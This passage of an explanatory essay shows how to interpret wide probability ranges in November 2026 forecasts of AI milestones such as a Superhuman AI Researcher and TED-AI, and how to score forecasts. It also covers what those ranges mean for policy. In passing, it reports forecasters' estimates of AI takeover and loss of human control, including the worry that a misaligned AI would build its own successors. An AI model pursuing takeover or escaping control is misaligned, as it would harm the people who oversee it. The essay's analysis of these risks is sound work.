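# How to evaluate wide probability ranges for near-term AI milestones and use them in policy

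## The forecasts and the question they raise for policy

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) usually concern a milestone, meaning a stated capability that may or may not exist by a given date. The forecaster gives the probability that it will, either as a single number or as a probability range, which has a lower and an upper figure for the same event, such as 35-65%. Officials who receive such a forecast have to decide how much weight to give it when they consider a law, a budget or a treaty. This became urgent in November 2026, when several well-known forecasters put milestones of enormous consequence within about a year.

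On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published two forecasts of near-term AI milestones in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* for the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. All six authors think a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) will likely arrive in 2027. Roughly, a company would rather have a SAR and no human researchers than the best human researchers in the world and no AI. The authors also give a 35-65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) will arrive before 2028. A TED-AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, and they describe it as AI that can automate all white-collar work. The SAR forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development substantially. The TED-AI forecast immediately follows it in the update and is best read under the same assumption.

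The authors based the word "likely" on several extrapolations. Their biggest single influence was a report from METR, a research nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, on how fast AI development now runs at the company Anthropic, but they also used other data. Extending the recent trend in "research taste" (the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running) gives a SAR in July or September 2027. Extending what staff report about their own productivity gains gives mid-2028. The group's main model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate of current acceleration, gives a median of February 2027. The authors say they wrote in haste and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt that any would overturn the main conclusions.

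They also argue that if a SAR is coming in 2027, it is extremely urgent to pause frontier AI development or slow it substantially, ideally through an industry-wide pause and then an international agreement. Their reasons are that companies are not on track to align a SAR (to make it reliably pursue what its developers intend), that using a misaligned one to build its own successors would be very dangerous, and that China could probably steal the training recipe. These reasons are separate from the forecast, so someone could accept every probability and still doubt that a pause would work, or favour a pause while rejecting the probabilities.

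### Other forecasts of the same weeks

In a podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel on 16 November, *Paul Christiano* (2026), Paul Christiano put "maybe a 1/3 chance" on superintelligence within one year if development does not slow. Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on OpenAI's board, but he was speaking as a private citizen. Superintelligence here means AI systems so much better than humans at almost everything that humans would have very little chance of competing with them or controlling them. He put the chance of AI actually taking over within the next year nearer 10% than 1%, and significantly more than 10% if developers press on at full speed. In public lectures the same month, he called a takeover something like a coin flip if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could. That estimate had no one-year limit.

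In his introduction to the interview, Patel mentions a one in three chance of superintelligence "powerful enough to overthrow the government". Christiano's probability for an actual overthrow or similar event is about a third as large, and a hurried reader could easily confuse the two.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews AI news in his newsletter thezvi, disagrees with the AI Futures Project about SAR in 2027. He puts the probability "under 50%", though "not so far under 50%". If nobody slowed down, he would be surprised, but not shocked, if there was still nothing close to a SAR by the end of 2028.

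The newest figures come from Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a conversation of 27 November between Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the AI Futures authors, and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo said AI research was slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027, but that it might take until 2028 or 2029. Erdil's main forecast was a 10-20% chance, over the next three years, of a "software-only singularity", a feedback loop in which AIs keep improving AI by many orders of magnitude on a fixed stock of computing hardware before the gains run out. His median date for full automation is 2040. Patel expects superintelligence by 2030 and explains why in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026).

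The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people selected for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments), gives much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert sees an 80% chance that most panellists will agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. AGI here means AI that is better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. If this happens, the median year is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. An expert who held both median views would therefore give AGI by 2050 a probability of 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. That is within the AI Futures range for TED-AI, but for a deadline more than twenty years later.

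The panel answered in April and May, before the METR report, so its dates cannot reflect the evidence that most changed the AI Futures forecasts. That evidence might not have changed the panel's dates nearly as much.

| Forecaster | Event | Window | Stated chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | SAR, without a deliberate slowdown | during 2027 | "likely" |
| Lifland and colleagues | TED-AI, without a deliberate slowdown | before 2028 | 35-65% |
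| Christiano, to Patel | Superintelligence, if development does not slow | one year from November 2026 | about 1 in 3 |
| Mowshowitz | SAR | during 2027 | somewhat under 50% |
| Kokotajlo, to Patel | Full automation of AI research | during 2027 | slightly over 50% |
| Erdil, to Patel | Software-only singularity | three years from November 2026 | 10-20% |
| LEAP experts, Forecasting Research Institute | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | by 2050 | 50% (median year) |

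### Why the figures do not form one series

The seven forecasts in the table differ in the capability, the deadline and what each forecaster assumes about the world. They are therefore not estimates of the same thing, and averaging the last column would not give the probability of any event.

AI research is one of the tasks at which a TED-AI must beat top experts, so a TED-AI would almost certainly count as a SAR too. A consistent forecaster therefore cannot give TED-AI before 2028 a higher probability than SAR by the same date. Leaving aside the small chance of a SAR in the last weeks of 2026, Mowshowitz's figure commits him to less than 50% for TED-AI before 2028, but that could mean 45% or 15%. An AI Futures author who favoured 65% for TED-AI would likewise be committed to at least 65% for SAR.

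Christiano's one in three doesn't show that he disagrees with the AI Futures authors, even though it is at or just below the bottom of their range. His deadline falls about six weeks earlier, and an AI that humans could neither compete with nor control seems a higher bar than one that outperforms top experts. He could hold to his figure and also give TED-AI a 45% chance (an assumed number) of arriving before 2028 without contradicting himself.

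The disagreement with LEAP is probably real. LEAP's definition of AGI is less demanding than TED-AI's in requiring 90th-percentile rather than top-expert performance, but stricter in covering "every" occupation rather than "virtually all" tasks. I doubt that such differences could account for a gap of two decades.

The conditions attached to a forecast matter as much as its definitions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* uses elections to distinguish ordinary questions from conditional ones. An ordinary question is whether the Democrats will win, while a conditional one is how a Democratic win would affect the chance of a stock market crash. The AI Futures forecasts are conditional on no slowdown. Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster gives TED-AI before 2028 a 50% chance if nobody slows development and 5% if somebody does, and puts the chance of a substantial slowdown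 at 20%. The overall probability is then 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 5%, or 41%. A government deciding whether to impose a pause needs the 50% figure, which is the chance if nobody acts, while a ministry planning for unemployment, with no say over a pause, needs the 41% figure, which accounts for the possibility of a slowdown.

### What a probability for a single event claims

A weather forecaster who gives a 35% chance of rain can count how often it rained on many similar days. Whether TED-AI will arrive before 2028 is a one-time question, with no similar years to count. Christiano acknowledges the same problem with AI takeover. He knows of no quantitative model or reference class (a set of comparable past cases) that would supply the probability, so any figure expresses someone's subjective opinion.

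An opinion of this kind still has definite content. Suppose a ticket pays £100 if TED-AI arrives before 2028 and nothing if it does not, with the price refunded if a deliberate slowdown intervenes. Someone who puts the probability at 35% would consider £35 a fair price for the ticket, so she would happily buy it at £20 or sell it at £50. If she would do neither, her probability is not 35%. Her probabilities must also be consistent with each other, as with SAR and TED-AI above, and she should revise them when she gets new evidence.

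A probability between 0 and 100% does not rule out either outcome. If 2028 begins without a TED-AI, that alone will not refute a forecaster who gave a 35% or a 65% chance of one by then, though it will count more heavily against the one who said 65%. It takes many forecasts to tell good judgement from luck. The standard test is calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match the frequency of events. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance will happen.

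No such test can begin until someone decides, by criteria fixed beforehand, whether each event happened. This is usually trivial for an election but may not be for TED-AI. In December 2027, an AI might outperform leading accountants on every trial anyone has devised, while most firms still employ accountants because of liability rules and habit. The AI Futures wording, that the AI "can automate" the work, would suggest that the milestone had arrived. An opponent would reply that trials leave out the messy parts of the job, and that firms would have switched if the AI could really do it. Unless the two sides had agreed in advance on what would count, each could claim to have been right.

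Some of the most quoted statements from that November make no prediction that could later be checked. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) collects several, including a remark by Ajeya Cotra of METR that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. The remark describes where a trend leads if it is simply extended. It leaves open whether Cotra thinks the extension is sound, and it does not commit her to a probability.

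### Two ways to misuse the range

An official who sets aside the 35-65% forecast because the range is so wide is in practice acting as if the probability were close to zero. The range does reflect the forecasters' uncertainty, but even its lower end is more than one chance in three. Someone who thinks the true figure is 2% disagrees with them just as sharply as if they had said exactly 50%, and should give a reason.

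Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally show it completing far shorter tasks than the influential forecasts project, and that the gap is growing. If he is right, 35% may well be too high. His argument is about the evidence, and it would apply equally to a forecast with no range.

The opposite mistake is to treat the upper end of the range, 65%, as the forecast, and then as a certainty. The full title of the AI Futures post somewhat encourages this by saying that the intelligence explosion (runaway progress as AIs improve AI) looks like it will happen in 2027 after all. But even the upper end leaves a 35% chance that no TED-AI arrives before 2028, and the lower end leaves a 65% chance. Patel, introducing the November conversation, likewise says that Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Kokotajlo was more guarded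 in his opening remarks, saying that full automation of AI research in 2027 is slightly more likely than not, and that a large acceleration afterwards is also more likely than not. If we assume a 55% chance of automation in 2027 and, if that happens, a 70% chance of a large acceleration within the same year, the chance of both is 38.5%.

Either mistake can do real damage because the proposed policies are large and hard to reverse. The AI Futures authors want a pause, and Christiano wants the companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had already published a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September, which appears in the reading list to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap*. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause, but he and Kokotajlo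 agree that the world needs a workable plan whichever of them is right about the dates.

Mowshowitz thinks it is clearly a mistake to dismiss the chance of superintelligence in 2027, but he also worries that some people now treat it as the baseline. He therefore considers a plan bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it stakes everything on 2027 with no fallback in case the crucial events come later.

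## Finding out what the range means

To avoid dismissing or inflating the 35-65% forecast, an official must first find out what the two numbers describe. Forecasters give ranges for at least five reasons, and ranges that look alike can support different conclusions depending on the reason. Asking the forecaster a question or two will usually show which one applies.

### Five things a range can be

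A range often runs from the lowest to the highest of several people's single probabilities. Asking each person for a number shows whether this is the case. If four forecasters answer 35%, 40%, 50% and 65%, the range describes a disagreement, and each may feel quite sure of their own figure.

One person can also hold an imprecise probability, which means that a set of probabilities represents her belief and she favours none of them. If her imprecise probability that TED-AI arrives before 2028 is 35-65%, she will buy the earlier £100 ticket below £35 and sell it above £65, but will refuse to trade at any price in between. Someone with a single probability is indifferent at only one price and will trade at any other.

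In other cases the range is an interval for a quantity or a date. Lifland and colleagues report METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that METR would not be surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times. The true speed-up lies either inside or outside that interval, even if nobody can measure it exactly. A range is an interval of this kind if the thing being estimated has a true value that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Percentages can also describe such quantities. For example, METR guesses that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI, which is an estimate of a share, not a probability.

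A range can also come from running several models, or one model with different assumptions. In one of their extrapolations, Lifland and colleagues get a SAR in December 2027 if staff reports of how much AI helps them are accurate, and in July 2027 if AI gave no meaningful help until a year ago. The five-month difference comes entirely from the choice of assumption. A reader can recognise this kind of range by asking which model or assumption produced each end. The forecaster may distrust both, so the range need not match anyone's opinion.

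Finally, a range may just be a rounded or hedged way of giving one number. Erdil's "maybe" 10-20% for a software-only singularity, which he gave in conversation, could well be an example. An interviewer can check by asking for a single figure, and then asking whether 8-22% would have done just as well. If the forecaster says 15% and agrees that the wider range would have done, the ends of the range carry little information, but they can still mislead readers. In his written introduction to the conversation, Patel puts Erdil's figure at "around 20%", the top of the range, and the deadline at "before 2029", although Erdil had spoken of the next three years. Anyone who read only the introduction would come away with a higher probability for a window almost a year shorter.

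### What the AI Futures authors may have meant

Six people wrote the TED-AI sentence, which begins "We also predict a 35-65% chance". They call the range a chance, so it is not an interval for a quantity or a date, but it is unclear from the sentence which of the other four kinds it is.

The range is most naturally read as a spread of different people's estimates, because the group's members keep their own forecasts. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo estimated that the length of coding task that AI can complete was doubling every 4 months, and Lifland estimated every 4.5 months. The update also reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder, an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers, had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

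Kokotajlo's later remarks don't fit this reading neatly. The November post describes him as the most bullish author, at least before the METR report, so one might expect the 65% to be his. But seventeen days later he told Patel that the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 was only slightly over 50%. To be consistent, he can't put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 much higher than that, perhaps at 55%. A colleague may now be more bullish than he is, or he may have changed his mind. The authors may also have picked a range with round endpoints, wide enough to cover everyone's view.

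The range seems less likely to be a spread across models. Most of the methods in the post produce a date for SAR, and the authors use their main model for forecasts beyond it. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), their overall views are based partly on modelling and partly on intuition.

One number from each of the six authors would resolve most of the ambiguity about what the range means. Until an official has those numbers, she can check whether her plans depend on which meaning is correct.

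| If 35-65% is | What follows for the official |
|---|---|
| a spread of six people | The midpoint may be nobody's view. If five authors said 35% and one said 65%, the average would be 40%. |
| an imprecise probability | No figure inside the range, including 50%, is the forecast. She needs a decision rule made for ranges. |
| a spread across models | She should find the assumption that separates 35% from 65% and ask whether anyone can check it. |
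| a rounded or hedged 50% | She can use 50%, but a policy that makes sense at 52% and not at 48% cannot rest on it. |

A simple average is one of several ways to combine six people's figures. If the six authors share a model and have discussed the evidence together, the spread of their figures gives little information about how far outsiders disagree.

### Wide intervals for dates

Intervals for dates cause a different confusion, because a very wide one can give a precise probability of arrival by a particular date. Suppose a forecaster is 80% sure that TED-AI will arrive between the end of 2027 and 2045. An 80% interval normally leaves 10% on each side, so she gives a 10% chance of arrival by the end of 2027 and a 10% chance of arrival after 2045 or never. Her answer for 2027 is exact, and it would still be 10% if the interval ran to 2100, but an official might see the eighteen-year interval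 and conclude that she has no idea. Some people instead choose the shortest interval that holds 80%, so it is worth asking whether the forecaster left equal chances on both sides.

A single date can mislead in a similar way. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) called their scenario *AI 2027*, and in November 2025 they added a note to clarify that 2027 was their most likely year for AGI when they published, but their medians were somewhat later. Both can be true because the most likely year can still have a low probability. For example, a forecaster might give 10% to arrival before 2027, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% to 2029 and less to each later year. That makes 2027 the most likely year, but the chance of arrival by the end of 2027 is only 30%, and the median falls in 2029.

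### When the width matters

A Bayesian expresses beliefs as probabilities and revises them by the rules of probability. For her, "50%" and "50%, but it could be anywhere from 35% to 65%" are equivalent when only one event matters, though the first may sound like a stronger claim. Suppose she thinks METR's report is equally likely to be right or too high, and would give TED-AI before 2028 a 65% chance if it is right and 35% if it is too high. Her probability is then 0.5 × 65% + 0.5 × 35%, or 50%. She should pay up to £50 for the ticket, the same as someone who only ever considered 50%.

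The same holds for any number of possible chances. If θ is the unknown chance, the probability she gives the event is the average of the possible values of θ, each weighted by how plausible she finds it. Two people whose beliefs about θ have the same mean therefore give the event the same probability, even if one person's range is much wider.

The argument for reducing a range to its midpoint requires weights for how plausible each value in the range is. A forecaster with an imprecise probability declines to assign those weights, so her range does not reduce to its midpoint. An official who treats all values from 35% to 65% as equally plausible is adding an assumption that the forecaster did not make. Several theorems also show that imprecise probabilities are hard to score fairly.

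Width matters a good deal once new evidence comes in. Assume that one forecaster considers every chance from 0 to 100% equally plausible, while another considers only those from 35% to 65%, again all equally. Both start at 50%. They then watch one success in a comparable trial, meaning a trial with the same unknown chance. Bayes' rule multiplies the weight on each value of θ by θ itself, because a success is twice as probable if the chance is 80% as it is if the chance is 40%. The new probability is the average of θ² divided by the average of θ:

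- For the wide belief, this is (1/3) ÷ (1/2), or 66.7%.
- For the narrow belief, it is 0.2575 ÷ 0.5, or 51.5%.

A failure would have moved the two forecasters to 33.3% and 48.5%, and five successes in a row would have moved them to 85.7% and 56.4%. They began with the same probability, but the first forecaster, whose belief was wide, would change it much more in response to a trial. An official who shared that wide belief would therefore have more reason to run the trial before deciding.

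It is hard to say what would count as a comparable trial for TED-AI. If an AI took over all the work of one accounting firm, that would be some evidence about whether AI can do the work of every profession, but the two outcomes would not have the same unknown probability. The calculation shows how the width of a range affects what we learn from a trial, but its numbers should not be applied to a real test.

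### Saying how confident the forecast is

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, reports likelihood and confidence on separate scales. Each likelihood term stands for a range of probabilities, so "likely" means 66-100% and "about as likely as not" means 33-66%. Confidence has five levels, from very low to very high, and the IPCC's authors judge it by the quality and amount of evidence and how well experts agree.

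US intelligence agencies follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, which defines "unlikely" as 20-45%, "roughly even chance" as 45-55% and "likely" as 55-80%. Analysts may also state their confidence in a judgement, but not in the same sentence as its likelihood, because readers tend to confuse the two. A busy minister who reads "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" could easily be unsure whether the confidence or the likelihood is high.

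The AI Futures range almost exactly matches the IPCC's "about as likely as not", but it covers parts of three separate terms under ICD 203. The other AI Futures forecast, that a SAR will "likely" arrive in 2027, is harder to translate. "Likely" means at least 66% on the IPCC's scale and at least 55% under ICD 203, but Kokotajlo, who signed the forecast, said he thought this slightly more likely than not. An official who read "likely" in the IPCC's sense would probably overestimate Kokotajlo's confidence.

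The group's previous update, in August, shows why it helps to keep likelihood and confidence separate. The AI Futures Project reported that its timelines had become only slightly shorter, but that better modelling and evidence had made it somewhat more confident in them. Within three months, the METR report had undermined the forecasts anyway. Lifland and colleagues estimate from the report that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive they had, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

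Friedman and Zeckhauser's *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* (2018) distinguishes three things "confident" can mean: the reliability of the evidence, the range of reasonable opinion, and how far new information is likely to change the judgement. In their survey experiment with national security professionals, each had its own effect on how people evaluated high-stakes decisions, so an official should ask which one a forecaster means. The wide and narrow beliefs in the example above differ in how far new information would move them.

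Readers misjudge likelihood terms even when they have an official scale to go by. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por, Broomell and colleagues, 2014) reports a study in which more than 10,000 people in 24 countries, working in 17 languages, read sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probability each was meant to convey. Their estimates were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, so they read "very likely" as too low a probability and "very unlikely" as too high. Estimates were closer to the official meanings when the numerical range was printed beside the words. The study tested members of the public, not ministers, but it gives AI Futures a good reason to put a number beside "likely".

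### Checking the question itself

Even a clear probability is of little use if nobody can tell what event it refers to. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* first had to make Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" more precise so that events could prove it true or false. The writer gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but wishes it had also made intermediate predictions that people could check sooner.

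TED-AI has a milder version of the problem because it has two descriptions, an AI that beats top experts at "virtually all" tasks and an AI that could automate "all" white-collar work. An AI as good as an ordinary accountant or lawyer, and much cheaper, might automate a great deal of white-collar work without beating any top expert. An AI could also meet the first description but not the second, because it fails at the few remaining tasks. A forecaster should say which description counts if an AI meets only one.

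The condition that nobody deliberately slows development needs the same care. Suppose a leading company halts training for six weeks in spring 2027, and no TED-AI has arrived by the end of the year. The forecasters could say that the condition failed and the forecast is void. Critics could answer that six weeks was too short to count as a "substantial" slowdown. Both sides should agree beforehand on a minimum, such as halving the computing power used for frontier training for at least three months.

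People easily drop the conditions attached to a forecast. Patel introduced Kokotajlo as someone who believes AI is likely to kill everyone within the next few years. Kokotajlo replied that he did not think so. He claimed that humans will probably lose control in a couple of years unless someone substantially slows the AI companies down.

The phrase "if nobody slows development" also has two meanings that are easy to confuse. It can refer to the futures in which nobody happens to slow development, or to what would happen if everyone refrained from slowing it, however alarming progress became. These give different probabilities when alarming progress makes a slowdown more likely. Suppose there is a 50% chance that early 2027 brings alarming progress. If it does, TED-AI has an 80% chance of arriving before 2028 without a slowdown, and governments have a 60% chance of imposing a slowdown. If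 it does not, those chances are 20% and 10%.

If governments never intervened, the chance of TED-AI would be 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20%, or 50%. But most of the futures without a slowdown are ones in which nothing alarming happened. Those futures have a total probability of 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9, or 65%, and TED-AI arrives in 25 of those 65 percentage points, so its chance among them is only 38.5%. For a government considering a pause, the relevant figure is again 50%.

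Publishing a forecast without any such condition can make it wrong. In the earlier example, the chance of TED-AI was 50% without a slowdown and 5% with one. Suppose that a higher published forecast makes governments more likely to act, so that the chance of a slowdown is always half the published figure. A forecaster who publishes 50% then creates a 25% chance of a slowdown, which cuts the probability of TED-AI to 38.75%. To be consistent, she would have to publish about 41%, which creates a slowdown chance of about 20% and so a probability of TED-AI of about 41%. Publishing a forecast can also make the predicted outcome more likely, for example by persuading companies or governments to race. Both effects are much weaker for a forecast of what happens without a slowdown, which is a good reason to ask for that kind of forecast.

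Another way to settle a question is to ask a panel for its opinion when the time comes. This avoids some arguments over definitions, but the forecast is then partly about the panel. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts what percentage of LEAP panellists would, in December 2030, pick each of three scenarios as the closest to reality. In the "rapid" scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer, among other things. The experts predicted, on average, that 23% of panellists would pick this scenario. In its first LEAP release, the Institute wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the scenario by 2030.

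Vote shares and probabilities can differ greatly. An expert who is certain that 23% of the panel will pick the rapid scenario, and that most will pick another, gives it no chance of winning the vote. A second expert, who sees a 23% chance that the whole panel picks it and a 77% chance that nobody does, gives it a 23% chance of winning. Both expect an average share of 23%, so readers can't tell from the published figure which view an expert holds. Even a unanimous vote would only mean that the panel judged the rapid scenario the closest of the three to what happened, so some of the things it describes might still not have happened.

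Several readers, including the blogger titotal, objected to the wording, and the Institute corrected it. In the revised report, the average expert expects 23% of panellists to say that the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario.

LEAP's later forecast for AGI is a genuine probability, but it too depends on the panel's opinion of whether AGI has arrived. An expert who expects AGI in 2040 but thinks most of her colleagues won't acknowledge it until 2050 should answer 2050.

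## Scoring a single probability

Once the deadline for a forecast has passed and both sides agree on what happened, they can score it with a scoring rule, which turns the stated probability and the outcome into a number. The usual rules take a single probability, so a range such as 35-65% has to be handled separately.

### The Brier and logarithmic scores

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed it in 1950, although *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence* mentions that the mathematician Bruno de Finetti also claimed to have invented it. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and lower is better for both scores.

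| Stated chance | Brier, if it happens | Brier, if it does not | Logarithmic, if it happens | Logarithmic, if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 0.4225 | 0.1225 | 1.050 | 0.431 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 65% | 0.1225 | 0.4225 | 0.431 | 1.050 |

A forecaster who says 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens, so anyone whose scores average more than 0.25 would have done better by answering 50% to every question.

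The two rules differ most when a confident forecaster is wrong. If an event happens after someone gave it a 1% chance, her Brier score is 0.98 and her logarithmic score is 4.6. If she gave it 0.1%, her Brier score barely changes, but her logarithmic score rises to 6.9. If she gave it zero, her logarithmic score is infinite, and so is her average, however many other questions she answers.

*Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) compared several organisations' forecasts of whether a solar flare would occur the next day. The Korean Space Weather Agency had a better average Brier score than Trinity College Dublin, 0.184 against 0.193. But its average logarithmic score was infinite, so it must have called a flare impossible or certain at least once and been wrong. The economist Reinhard Selten objected to the logarithmic rule because it treats such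 a mistake as "an unforgivable sin". The penalty has some justification, since someone who really gives an event zero probability could never raise it by Bayes' rule, whatever she saw. But a sceptic who thinks TED-AI has a 0.3% chance of arriving before 2028 might write 0% just because a survey asks for whole percentages. If TED-AI did arrive by then, that rounding would make her average logarithmic score infinite, however good her other forecasts were.

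Published scores also follow different conventions. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) treats scores as rewards, so higher is better. It adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles the size of every Brier score. A forecast of 50% therefore scores −0.5.

### Why honest reports score best

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe. It is strictly proper if they expect a worse score from any other report.

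It takes only a few lines to show that the Brier score is strictly proper. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is p but reports q. She thinks there is a probability p that the event happens, which would give her a score of (1−q)², and a probability 1−p that it does not, which would give her q². Her expected score is:

p(1−q)² + (1−p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = p(1−p) + (q−p)²

If a forecaster believes an event has probability p and reports q, her expected Brier score is p(1−p) + (q−p)², where lower is better. Her report cannot change the first term, which depends only on her belief. The second term is zero if she reports her belief and positive otherwise, so the Brier score is strictly proper. The logarithmic score is strictly proper too. Her expected score is then −p ln q − (1−p) ln(1−q), which calculus shows is lowest at q = p.

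Some natural-looking rules fail this test, such as scoring forecasts by the absolute difference between probability and outcome, without squaring it. Under that rule, someone who believes 35% would expect an error of 0.455 if she said so, but only 0.35 if she said zero. *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein, 2017) illustrates the problem with a random draw from an urn that holds one red, one green and one blue ball. Giving each colour a one in three chance produces a total error of 4/3, whichever ball is drawn, while giving every colour zero produces a total error of only 1, even though one of the colours must be drawn.

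A proper scoring rule gives forecasters a reason to be honest, but it may be a weak one. An author who believes the probability is 50% but reports 65% to alarm the public worsens her expected Brier score from 0.25 to 0.2725, and she might accept that in return for press coverage.

De Finetti preferred scores to bets for finding out what people believe. A forecaster who has to name a price for the £100 ticket may set it above what she thinks the ticket is worth if she guesses that the other person wants to buy. A scoring rule removes this incentive because she isn't trading with anyone.

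Scoring also exposes inconsistent forecasts. Suppose someone accepts that any TED-AI would also be a SAR, but gives SAR a 40% chance and TED-AI a 50% chance by the same date. If she had said 45% for both, her two Brier scores would have had a lower total in every possible case:

- If neither arrives, the total is 0.405 instead of 0.41.
- If only a SAR arrives, it is 0.505 instead of 0.61.
- If both arrive, it is 0.605 instead of 0.61.

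Schervish and colleagues prove that for any inconsistent set of forecasts, some consistent set would score better whatever happened, if the scoring rules are strictly proper and continuous.

Scoring conditional forecasts well is harder. The standard method counts the score only if the condition holds, so a forecaster does best by reporting the chance of TED-AI among the futures in which no slowdown happens. In the earlier example with alarming progress, she would do best under a proper score by reporting 38.5%, but a government considering a pause needed the 50% figure. This mismatch is difficult to fix because if governments intervene, nobody will observe what would have happened otherwise.

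### Splitting up an average score

A forecaster's average Brier score depends partly on her skill and partly on how hard the questions were. Dimitriadis and colleagues credit Allan Murphy, writing in 1973, with pioneering the method of separating these influences:

average Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + base-rate uncertainty

To calculate a forecaster's calibration error, we group the events she gave the same probability, then square the difference between that probability and the fraction of those events that happened. To calculate discrimination, we square the difference between that fraction and the base rate b, the fraction of all events that happened. We average both squared differences over all her forecasts. Base-rate uncertainty is b(1−b).

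Suppose a forecaster gives ten events a 70% chance, and six happen, and gives another ten a 20% chance, and three happen. The base rate is 45%, because nine of the 20 events happened.

| Part | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | average of (0.7 − 0.6)² and (0.2 − 0.3)² | 0.010 |
| Discrimination | average of (0.6 − 0.45)² and (0.3 − 0.45)² | 0.0225 |
| Base-rate uncertainty | 0.45 × 0.55 | 0.2475 |
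| Average Brier score | 0.010 − 0.0225 + 0.2475 | 0.235 |

Answering 45%, the base rate, to all 20 questions would have scored 0.2475. This forecaster did only about 5% better, though she didn't know the base rate in advance. If she had said 60% and 30% instead of 70% and 20%, she would have had no calibration error and scored 0.225.

These results don't show that she is overconfident. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would rarely see exactly seven of ten events happen after giving each a 70% chance, and exactly two of ten after giving each a 20% chance. With groups this small, luck alone would give such a forecaster an average calibration error of 0.0185, more than the 0.010 in the example.

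Real forecasters use many different probabilities, so the analyst has to choose which ones to group together, and that choice can change the result. Dimitriadis and colleagues avoid making this choice by hand with a procedure that forms the groups from the data. It assumes only that events with higher forecasts happen at least as often as events with lower ones.

Scores on different questions are hard to compare because base-rate uncertainty varies between them. If only 5% of the events on a list happen, a forecaster who says 5% every time scores 0.0475 without distinguishing the events that happen from those that don't. She would look far better than the forecaster in the table, who faced harder questions. Gneiting and Raftery say that scores are directly comparable only if they cover exactly the same cases. Analysts often try to correct for difficulty by reporting a "skill score", the percentage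 improvement over a simple reference forecast such as the 5% above. But Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper, even if the underlying score is proper. For skill scores based on the Brier score, the gain from misreporting a probability becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

### How little one outcome tells

Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, warns that a good method for deciding who has forecast better so far may be a poor one for deciding who will do better in future. If a TED-AI arrives before 2028, a forecaster who said 65% will have given that outcome 1.86 times as much probability (0.65 ÷ 0.35) as a rival who said 35%. If none arrives, this likelihood ratio will be 1.86 to 1 in the rival's favour. In either case, an official who initially thought both were equally likely to be the better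 forecaster should be only about 65% confident in the winner, even after more than a year of waiting.

Gneiting and Raftery explain that the difference between two forecasters' logarithmic scores is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. For independent questions, we can add up these differences. Suppose one forecaster says 65% every time and is right about the chances, while the other says 35%. The better forecaster gains 0.619, the logarithm of 1.86 (65 ÷ 35), on 65% of questions and loses the same amount on 35%, for an average gain of 0.186 per question. A likelihood ratio of 20 to 1 has a logarithm of 3.00, so reaching it takes about 3.00 ÷ 0.186, or 16, questions on average.

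After 16 questions, there is only about a 50% chance that the ratio is 20 to 1 or better, and a 7% chance that the worse forecaster is ahead. Telling forecasters apart takes many more questions when their probabilities are closer together. For forecasts of 50% and 65%, the average rises to about 65 questions.

A single outcome can still be strong evidence about a forecaster who was very confident. If one forecaster gave TED-AI a 2% chance of arriving within a year and another gave it 50%, its arrival would favour the second by 25 to 1, but a year without it would favour the first by less than 2 to 1.

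### Questions that share a cause

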